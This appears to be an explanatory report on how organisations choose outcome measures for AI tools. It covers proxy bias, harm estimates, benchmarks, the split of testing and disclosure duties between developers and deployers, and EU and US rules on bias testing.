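An outcome measure is the quantity by which an organisation judges success or harm. A careful trial or a year of monitoring is of little use if it tracks the wrong quantity. For example, a clinic can easily count how often nurses rewrite its AI-drafted replies, but its patients care about getting the right treatment in time. Organisations in different sectors want different things from the same model, so they can't simply copy each other's measures.

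### From a purpose to a measure

Getting from a purpose to a measure takes six choices. For the clinic, they might be:

1. **The outcome that matters.** Patients who need urgent care get it in time.
2. **A measurable stand-in.** The clinic cannot follow every patient closely, so it counts emergency hospital visits by patients whose reply told them to wait.
3. **The comparison.** It makes the same count for replies that staff wrote without the tool.
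4. **The tolerated harm.** It decides in advance how many such visits would make it stop using the tool.
5. **The groups compared.** It counts separately for patients over 80 and for those who write in a second language.
6. **The time horizon.** It looks at the seven days after each reply, which is long enough to reveal a missed heart attack but not a missed cancer.

Many published measures skip some of these choices. In a review also called *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles. About 57% assessed the model, 43% its output, and only 25% how people interact with the output, with some measures falling into more than one category. The researchers found little documentation of how the measures related to harm users experience, or of what result should prompt a change to the system. Their search ended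 in early 2024, so newer measures may do better.

### When spending stands in for need

The most damaging choice is often what to measure in place of the intended outcome. American software that selected patients for extra care used the cost of care to represent need, and *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) drew on records to show what went wrong.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to qualify.

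The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, actual costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the more accurately the software predicted costs, the more closely its predictions reproduced this gap.

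To see how much the choice of stand-in mattered, the researchers trained new versions of the software on the same kind of data to predict different things. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the software predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The patients chosen by the second version accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those chosen by the first. A hospital trying to control spending could therefore consider the second version worse, while one trying to help the sickest patients would consider it better.

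Doctors could decide whom to enrol, but their review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random.

Cost and illness are highly correlated, so cost would have passed a simple check of whether the two rise together. A better check is to compare people who have the same true outcome and see whether the stand-in is also the same for each group. Even a count of chronic conditions could fail that check, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also examined blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results, which confirmed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

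If several measures could plausibly stand in for an outcome, an organisation can test them all. *Construct Validity* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) outlines a method for economists that a school could adapt. The school lists its candidate measures, states how a good measure should behave, and discards any that behave differently. For example, it might require a measure of learning to have a correlation of at least 0.5 with next year's exam scores. Suppose the correlations are 0.15 for minutes of practice, 0.55 for exercises completed and 0.70 for scores on an unaided quiz. The school drops minutes of practice and estimates the tutor's effect with the other two measures. If the estimates are 0.12 and 0.04 standard deviations, it should report both, not only the larger.

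Dell and Rambachan also warn that a measure can stop working once people make decisions with it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The share of drafts that nurses send unedited may be a reasonable sign of quality until managers start rewarding a high share, which gives nurses a reason to stop correcting drafts.

### Measures for four sectors

The table suggests a starting point for four uses. Each entry still needs a comparison, a limit and a time horizon.

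| Use | Benefit | Harm | Fairness | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Recruits who perform well after a year | Strong applicants rejected | Shortlisting rates for equally qualified people in each group | The employer has performance records, and the tool's supplier may have the scores |
| Patient advice | Patients who reach the right level of care in time | Urgent cases told to wait | Missed urgent cases by age, language and disability | The clinic has the messages, and hospitals have later visits |
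| Tutoring | Scores on an exam taken without AI | Wrong explanations that nobody corrects | Gains of pupils who started behind, compared with the rest | The school has exam results, and the tutor's supplier has the conversations |
| Lending | People who get a loan and repay it | Borrowers who default, and refusals of people who would have repaid | Refusal rates among people in each group who would have repaid | The lender has repayments but may not know applicants' race |

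In hiring and lending, nobody observes the outcome for people the tool turns down. A lender can get some of this missing data by approving a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off. If 170 out of 200 repay, the lender can estimate that about 85% of the similar people it refuses would have repaid. Whether those refusals are mistakes depends on how many defaults the lender can afford. An employer can rarely hire at random, but it can ask experienced staff to review a sample of rejected applications without seeing the tool's scores.

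Sectors also differ in how long outcomes take to appear. A clinic may learn of a dangerous reply within days, and a school can measure learning after a term or a year. A mortgage can last for decades, so a lender has to use a stand-in such as missed payments in the first two years. That measure will make a loan look safe if the payments start low and rise in the third year.

### The same error rate in two sectors

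Two tools with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. A rough estimate is

expected harm = number of uses × error rate × share of errors not corrected × average harm per uncorrected error

The table applies this to a school's tutor and a clinic's reply tool, each wrong 5% of the time. The figures are illustrative.

| | Tutor | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 10,000 | 10,000 |
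| Wrong answers | 500 | 500 |
| Share corrected in time | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong answers left | 50 | 150 |
| Harm from each | 20 minutes of extra teaching | 1 in 50 delays urgent care |
| Total harm | About 17 hours of teaching | 3 delayed patients |
| Limit set in advance | 30 hours | 0.1 delayed patients |

The school's tool is within its limit, but the clinic's exceeds its limit by a factor of 30. To meet the limit, the clinic could cut the error rate from 5% to about 0.17%, or raise the share of errors that nurses catch from 70% to 99%. It could also stop using the tool for questions that might be urgent, which would reduce the harm from each remaining error.

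The clinic should also compare the tool with its own staff. If nurses writing without the tool delay urgent care for five patients in every 10,000, the tool is safer than current practice even though it exceeds the limit. The clinic might then decide that the limit was unrealistic, but it should say so rather than quietly raise the limit after seeing the results.

### What one mammography trial measured

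Even when researchers agree on what to count, different outcomes can lead to different conclusions. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial of an AI system built for breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, in which the system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

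The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The table combines this rate with the detection and workload figures that *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives for the same trial.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
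| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the 12% fall in interval cancers was not (p = 0.41). Based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, about 82 women had interval cancers after AI-supported screening and about 93 after screening without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial cannot establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

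Sensitivity could rise clearly without a clear fall in interval cancers because of how the two are related:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening/(cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening.

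Finding more cancers is valuable if earlier treatment helps those women. But some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and detecting them (overdiagnosis) leads to needless treatment. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), which is encouraging, but the researchers reported this only descriptively.

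The trial was designed only to test whether AI made interval cancers much more common. The researchers set the margin at 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval was just inside it, at 18%. With a margin of 15%, AI would have failed the test on the same data. A 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The data alone can't determine whether that risk is acceptable in return for 44% less reading. A hospital short of radiologists might accept it, while a woman who attends screening might not.

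In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of five screening services, an AI system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It also recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.5%. That is roughly two more cancers and ten more recalls per 1,000 women, and someone who counted only cancers would miss the extra recalls.

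### One common score

General-purpose models have no single agreed outcome measure comparable to interval cancers in breast screening. One response is to give every model the same broad test and publish a single score. GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) developed at OpenAI, is a prominent example. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task would take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

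Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now runs its own version of GDPval on the 220 public tasks. A panel of judges compares pairs of models' work, and the company converts the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of these three could be due to chance.

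The main argument for a common score is practical. A small charity with no testing team, or an organisation in a sector with no test of its own, can use it to rule out weak models. One group of specialists can also maintain a common test better than dozens of sectors could maintain their own. In September 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis described keeping some of the test data in its wider index private, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test.

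Evaluators have to decide how much each kind of work counts in an overall score. The public part of GDPval has five tasks per occupation, so an average that counts every task equally reflects how OpenAI sampled the tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) instead weights sectors by their contribution to GDP and occupations by employment. Those weights suit its question about economic value, but mistakes in a larger sector are not necessarily more harmful.

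A common score can also leave out what matters most to a deployer. GDPval excludes tasks that need personal information or communication between people, which rules out much of a clinic's inbox and a tutor's conversations. An overall score can also hide differences between formats. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, matched or beat professionals on 47.6% of the public tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), its win rate was 46% on PDF documents but only 14% on plain text. That model is now old, but a clinic that sends plain-text replies would still want separate figures for each format.

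An Elo rating reflects only how often judges prefer one model's work to another's, so the preferred work may still contain a dangerous mistake. Even the experts who graded the original GDPval agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

### Separate measures for each sector

Another approach is to let each sector write its own tests, which draws on the sector's expertise. HealthBench, also from OpenAI, is an example. The Decoder reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create its 5,000 medical conversations. Doctors also wrote the marking criteria, which cover accuracy, communication and whether the model sends people to medical care when it should, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*. A newer test, HealthBench Professional, ranks models noticeably differently from a common index, based on scores for both that OpenAI published in September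 2026.

| Model | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 56.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 60.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.7 | 52.1% |

The leader on the index comes fourth on the health test. The two rankings have a correlation of only 0.09, though six models are too few to establish how closely such rankings agree in general. The health scores also call for caution because OpenAI designed the test, ran it on its competitors' models and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade their answers. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5, so Fable 5.1's score partly reflects Opus 5's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer versions of their leading models.

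A larger comparison also gives some support to specific tests. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) generated benchmarks for individual occupations and found that their scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations. In most comparisons, these benchmarks predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general ability tests did.

Sector tests can also build a profession's view of harm into the scoring. In the legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material fabrication. This rule makes sense for law, where a lawyer could lose a case over one false citation, but it would be too strict for a brainstorming tool.

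One argument against relying only on sector tests is that a sector is still very broad. HealthBench covers 26 specialties and 49 languages, so its average has the same weighting problem as GDPval's. Sector tests can also miss much of their sector. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests of AI in mental health concentrated on emergencies and left out everyday stress and difficult relationships. The new test, which more than 80 licensed experts helped build, is meant to fill this gap.

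Tests also go out of date. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the model scored 100% on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge. A hospital can no longer use MedQA to tell the best models apart.

Some uses also belong to more than one sector. A workplace mental health chatbot affects both employment and health, and a company could choose whichever sector's measures made the chatbot look better. If every sector defines "error" and "harm" differently, a regulator will struggle to see that the same model is failing in several sectors.

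### A small common core

One compromise, used in medicine, is the core outcome set, a short list of outcomes that every trial of treatments for a condition should measure and report. Researchers can add others. Without a shared list, one trial might report only pain and another only mobility, and their results couldn't be combined. The list also makes it harder for researchers to leave out an outcome because the result was disappointing.

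General-purpose AI has no widely adopted equivalent, but a core for deployers might contain:

- serious errors that reached a person, per 1,000 uses;
- the share of errors that somebody corrected in time;
- the main outcome compared with practice without the tool;
- all of these results for each affected group;
- how long the follow-up lasted, and how many people it lost.

Each sector would define what counts as a serious error and add its own outcomes, such as exam scores for tutoring or loan defaults for lending. The clinic and the school in the earlier example could both report a 5% error rate, along with the share of errors corrected, which was 70% at the clinic and 90% at the school. The lower correction rate helps explain why the same error rate matters more at the clinic.

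Shared definitions would also let small deployers pool their results. Suppose ten clinics use the same application, have similar patients and define serious errors the same way, and each finds none in 1,000 randomly chosen replies. By the rule of three, one clinic's result is consistent with a serious error rate of up to 0.3%, while the combined results lower that limit to 0.03%.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect because medical core sets usually cover one condition, such as rheumatoid arthritis, whereas general-purpose models have thousands of uses. A "serious error" in tutoring is very different from one in lending, so ranking the two sectors by their rates of serious error would be misleading. Agreeing on a core set also takes time, and the models may change before a committee finishes. Some deployers might treat the minimum list as all they need to measure.

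These problems would be smaller if the cross-sector list were very short and particular uses, such as replying to patients or screening job applicants, had their own fuller core sets. This seems better than either alternative for judging a deployment, because the short list makes results comparable across sectors and the fuller sets keep them relevant to each use.

### Who chooses the measures

Every measure requires someone to decide what counts as success and how much harm to accept. Specialists usually make these decisions. Doctors wrote HealthBench's criteria, and professionals judged work from their own occupations for GDPval. These specialists know what good work looks like, but the people affected may have different priorities. A patient may care more than a doctor about understanding a reply, and a job applicant may want an explanation that a recruiter might not think to measure.

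When patients with rheumatoid arthritis joined researchers' meetings on outcomes in 2002, they pointed out that the core set of outcomes didn't include fatigue, which mattered greatly to them. A later meeting recommended measuring it in trials. The researchers had left fatigue out because they did not live with the disease, though they had made no technical mistake with the outcomes they already measured.

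Consultations on AI testing do not always seek out such people. In autumn 2026, the UK's National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement, asked for evidence on gaps in AI testing. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) lists the groups the laboratory wanted to hear from: assurance providers, developers, organisations that buy or use AI, researchers, regulators and standards bodies. The list does not include patients, pupils or job applicants. The questionnaire also had no separate sector category for media, sport, culture or the creative industries, although people in those fields could choose "Other".

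A sensible division of work would give people affected by a tool a say in which harms to count and let specialists decide how to measure them. The organisation that answers for the tool would then set the threshold and publish its reasons before seeing the results. Dell and Rambachan want thresholds to rest on earlier evidence, benchmarks, expert judgement or knowledge of the setting. A clinic can use such evidence to work out how many patients a given threshold would put at risk, but it still has to justify accepting that number to the patients.

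Involving affected people does not guarantee agreement. Some women would accept more false alarms for a better chance of finding a cancer, and others would not. The people who volunteer may also not represent everyone affected. A bank that consults its customers will not hear from applicants it refused, so it has to contact them separately.

If people still disagree, the organisation can report whether the tool passes under each proposed limit. Most people may also accept a limit that leaves a small group badly served. If 5% of a clinic's patients are over 80, even a very high error rate for them will barely change the overall rate. The clinic should therefore set a separate limit for that group as well as one for everyone, and check enough of the group's cases to know whether the tool meets the group's limit.

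## Dividing the duties to test and disclose

Neither a recruitment firm nor the developer of the model it uses can do all the testing alone, because the firm cannot study how training shaped the model's scores and the developer cannot see whom the firm interviews. Raman and colleagues propose sharing the work by requiring developers and deployers to gather particular kinds of information and disclose it to people who can act on it. They prefer this to holding every tool to a fixed result, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, because what counts as fair depends on the use.

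### What each side would find out

Raman and colleagues look for unfairness at three levels. At the model level, they look at output. Speech recognition software, for example, makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. At the system level, they look at what an organisation does with the output. If a court uses the software for its transcripts, the mistakes enter the official record. At the society level, they look at the combined effect of many such decisions on who gets justice, jobs or healthcare.

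The table applies the proposal to the shortlisting tool.

| Level | Possible unfairness | Developer's part | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Lower scores for older applicants | Study which stage of training causes the gap, and whether later training removes it | Run paired audits with its own job descriptions |
| System | Recruiters who never look past the top ten | Share what it knows about the model's weaknesses | Compare final shortlists across groups, and check how often staff overrule the tool |
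| Society | Many employers rejecting the same people | Disclose which organisations use the model, and for what | Disclose what it uses the tool for, and whom the tool affects |

The developer would research which biases survive from early training to the finished model, whether further training can reduce them, and how easily users can get around the safeguards. A developer that could not afford this research would have to disclose more so that outsiders could do it. Disclosing customers also helps because, when a tool discriminates, the developer and the deployer can each blame the other, and outsiders cannot trace the cause without knowing who supplied what to whom.

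Raman and colleagues would require developers to fix blatant faults, such as a dataset in which every picture of a group is offensive, but not to remove all bias from a model. A model trained never to produce racist language might be useless for finding the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying a home. They also do not yet ask developers to publish training data, because researchers cannot reliably tell from the data how fair a later use will be.

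Deployers would disclose which social groups their users belong to, how the system stores and uses what it learns about each person, and what people use it for. They would also combine tests done before and after launch, with real and invented data, and by insiders and outsiders. For example, a recruitment firm could test its tool on real, old applications before launch. After launch, incident reports from the public can reveal a shocking answer, but applicants can't report that a model lowered their score if they never learn that it did.

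### One exchange about a shortlisting tool

Suppose the recruitment firm and the developer follow this proposal. Before launch, the developer sends the firm the exact version of the model, the uses it advises for and against, and its own test results for age, race and gender. It also warns that the last stage of training made the model slightly less favourable to older applicants.

The firm then tests its finished tool. It writes 1,500 pairs of résumés that list the same recent jobs and differ only in the year of graduation, so that one applicant seems to be about 30 and the other about 55. The tool shortlists only the younger applicant in 40 pairs and only the older one in 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The firm also compares its real shortlists across age groups. It tells the developer that it uses the model to rank applicants, and lists the kinds of job and the countries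 involved.

Six months later the developer updates the model, and notifies the firm. The firm reruns the same pairs. This time the tool shortlists only the younger applicant in 120 pairs and only the older one in 40, a gap of 80/1,500, or 5.3 percentage points. McNemar's test gives

(|120 − 40| − 1)²/(120 + 40) = 39

which is far above the 3.84 needed for significance. The firm goes back to the old version, and its staff reread the applications that the new one rejected. It sends the developer its instructions, the pairs and the counts. Since the firm invented the résumés, no applicant's details leave the building.

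The developer runs the pairs through both versions of the model with a generic hiring instruction. If the gap appears again, the update has probably changed how the model treats age in other recruiters' tools too, and the developer has to warn them. If the gap appears only with the firm's own instructions, it comes from the combination of the update and those instructions. For example, the firm might have asked for "up to date" candidates, and the new version might treat a recent degree as a sign of that. The firm can reword its instructions and retest, while the developer tells other recruiters to check theirs for similar wording.

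### Whether disclosure would be enough

A company can disclose a fault without fixing it, and Raman and colleagues accept that transparency does not guarantee accountability. They can point to only a handful of cases where publicity was enough, such as audits of predictive policing that led to some systems being suspended. Voluntary disclosure also looks unreliable, because companies' scores on the transparency index have recently fallen. Raman and colleagues conclude that regulators have to compel companies to disclose.

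Even if disclosure were compulsory, a regulator would still have to decide whether a gap of 5.3 points is too large under discrimination law or a sector's own rules. The objection is therefore a good reason not to replace enforceable rules on discrimination with disclosure. It is a weak reason to reject disclosure, because an applicant or a court can do little with a ban on discrimination if nobody has looked for it.

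Raman and colleagues want lighter duties for smaller organisations, since the cost of heavy ones would favour large companies. They would base the duties on how severe the harm could be, whether people can avoid the system, how widely an organisation uses it and who bears the harm. Computing power would be a poor guide, because even a simple statistical model can do serious harm in lending or in allocating organs for transplant.

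These criteria may require more testing than an organisation can afford. A two-doctor clinic has little money for testing, but its patients can come to as much harm as a large hospital's. A small firm also needs as many cases as a large one to detect a given gap. The best answer is probably for the supplier of a finished tool to run the expensive tests once for all its customers, and for each customer to check a small sample of its own cases. That would not help a clinic that builds its own tool directly on a model. Such a clinic may have to limit itself to uses where a mistake does little harm.

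Disclosure can also breach confidentiality. A developer's customer list has commercial value, and conversations with chatbots can reveal people's drug use, sexual preferences and home addresses. Raman and colleagues reply that disclosure need not be public. A regulator or certification body could hold the customer list, and perhaps only auditors and public agencies would see data on users' groups. They admit that such data could still help a hostile government find non-citizens or gay people. The firm in the example avoided this risk by inventing its pairs, but to compare its real shortlists by race, it would need to know applicants' race. It could ask applicants to volunteer this information and keep the answers from the recruiters.

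### What European law requires

The EU AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give firms that build on it the information they need to understand its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), this part of the Act has applied since 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

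These duties do little to address fairness in a particular use. Raman and colleagues observe that the code of practice for general-purpose models prioritizes serious incidents and malfunctions over the accumulated effects of biased output. A developer has to describe its model to a recruitment firm but does not have to test the model for recruitment.

The duties for high-risk systems are closer to what the firm needs. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of high-risk uses, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. The Act's "provider", the company that puts such a system on the market or into service, will have to manage the system's risks, examine its data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The data must be relevant and representative enough, and as complete and accurate as the provider can reasonably make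 it. Raman and colleagues note that this wording is softer than an earlier draft's. Deployers will have to follow the instructions, monitor the system and tell the provider about risks they find. Like Raman and colleagues' proposal, the Act sets no numerical limit on unfairness.

A firm that repurposes a model can have both sets of duties. If the recruitment firm turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for sorting CVs, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system as well as its deployer, even though it did not train the model. The provider's duties then fall on the organisation that chose the use, which may be much less able to test the model than the developer is.

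None of the high-risk duties applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated 8 July, postponed them. The law came into force on 27 July, according to euaiact.com's guide of the same name.

| Kind of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
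| AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and the amendment mostly postponed them. Job applicants might object instead that the requirements are now too weak, since recruiters have another 16 months in which the Act does not require them to check for bias. Europe's ordinary discrimination law still applies.

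A company that follows one of the standards can be presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Before a standard can carry that presumption, the European Commission has to review it and list it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

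A draft of prEN 18283, a standard on bias, was published in November 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards institute DIN, describes the standard's measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias from data or algorithm design. The scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification". This wording suits tools with different purposes, but it could leave a gap if the companies' specification never mentions, say, applicants who took a career break. Critics may also have to wait for changes, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary measure that lets them skip the final vote on a standard after a positive public enquiry and leave the comments for the next version.

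The Digital Omnibus also added an Article 4a on detecting bias, which appears in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. According to a summary from the Council of the EU, the original proposal would have let providers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, with safeguards. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies replied in January 2026 that such processing should still be allowed only when strictly necessary. The recruitment firm faces the same conflict when it wants to compare its shortlists by race.

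### What American law requires

US employers may not discriminate in hiring, whatever tool they use, and federal law covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. But federal law places no general duty on a model's developer to send employers its test results. Federal enforcement has also weakened since April 2025, when the president ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, although applicants can still sue. Some states have added to their own discrimination laws. Illinois, for example, amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI in employment from 1 January 2026, according to the AI Law Tracker.

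Colorado's new law more closely resembles the exchange between the firm and the developer. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect and that businesses criticised for its broad duties on risk management and impact assessment, as Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* describes. The governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026, and the new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

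It covers tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. Most healthcare providers are exempt, except when they act as employers. The table compares it with the EU's rules step by step.

| Step | Colorado, from January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Developer describes uses and limits | Yes, if it supplied the tool for such decisions | Yes, for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
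| Developer announces important changes | Yes | It has to keep its documentation up to date |
| Somebody tests for bias | No such duty | The provider of a high-risk system, from December 2027 |
| Deployer reports faults to its supplier | No such duty | Yes, for high-risk uses from December 2027 |
| Deployer tells the people affected | Before the decision, and again within 30 days of an adverse one | Yes, for high-risk uses from December 2027 |

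Colorado thus requires the developer to inform the firm and the firm to inform the applicant, but it does not require the firm to report back to the developer. A rejected applicant can ask for the name and version of the tool, correct wrong facts and request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the evidence and not simply accept the tool's output. The firm does not have to run any paired audits.

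These duties may not cover general-purpose models. A developer owes its customers documentation only if somebody marketed, configured or contracted the tool for decisions of this kind. The developer may therefore owe the recruitment firm nothing if the firm builds its shortlisting tool on a model sold for general use, but the duties probably apply if the developer contracts to supply a model for a recruitment product.

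Only the attorney general can enforce these disclosure duties. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company normally gets 60 days to fix it, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. That is very little for a law that covers so many employers, lenders and insurers.

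The law may have more effect through discrimination cases that applicants could bring anyway. A court has to divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did, and neither company can generally use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination onto the other. Both must keep records, which may include version numbers and logs of changes, for at least three years. Such records could help a court decide whether the update or the firm's instructions caused the age gap in the example.

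The details were still in dispute in late 2026. The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, and published an interim draft on 6 October with a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the promise is not binding, and asked for the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

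California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. They apply only when a business uses a tool's output without human involvement, and they mostly exempt smaller businesses (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), whereas Colorado has no exemption based on size. But California gives employers a reason to test their tools that Colorado does not. Businesses normally have to let people opt out or appeal to a human, but an employer can avoid this if its tool only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception would be wise to have evidence of both validity and fairness.

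State laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, barely address fairness. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, concern catastrophes such as mass casualties. A developer could comply with both without checking whether its model treats older applicants worse than younger ones.

### Outside testers and what they need

Developers and deployers both have an interest in favourable test results, so governments and companies increasingly look to third parties to do the testing. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance, meaning services that check whether an AI system is trustworthy. It valued the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and thought it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting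 AI came down, which would take growth of about 30% a year. Independent firms made up only a small part of this market, and a large market would not show that the checks are any good. The government that published the roadmap has since left office.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do. Raman and colleagues attribute this partly to the law's exemption for tools with human oversight, although research has found that such oversight often fails to prevent bias.

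Access is often disputed. Insiders can do studies that outsiders cannot, such as OpenAI's comparison of its chatbot's answers to users from different backgrounds, which required sensitive internal data. But a company also decides what to study and publish. Raman and colleagues therefore support wider access for outside auditors, legal protection for their work and common standards for audits. Access can also change an evaluator's conclusion, as when METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the public version had left out.

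Getting access can make an assessor less independent. The Center for Democracy and Technology lists a proposal to place assessors inside AI companies. They would see far more, but an assessor who needs the company's permission to return may hesitate to criticise it. A company that chooses and pays its own assessor can also look for a lenient one, or hire several and publish the best result. The outside testers in Singapore's pilot had no power to stop an application, whereas Relins and Birks want policing to have a body with regulatory powers.

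A regulator could reduce these pressures by assigning assessors itself and paying them from a levy on the industry. It could also require assessors to state in every audit report who paid them, which version they tested and what the company withheld. For the shortlisting tool, the assessor would need access to both the developer and the recruiting firm. It could miss an age gap that depends on the firm's instructions if it tested only the developer's model, and it could not tell from the firm's records alone whether other recruiters' tools had the same fault.
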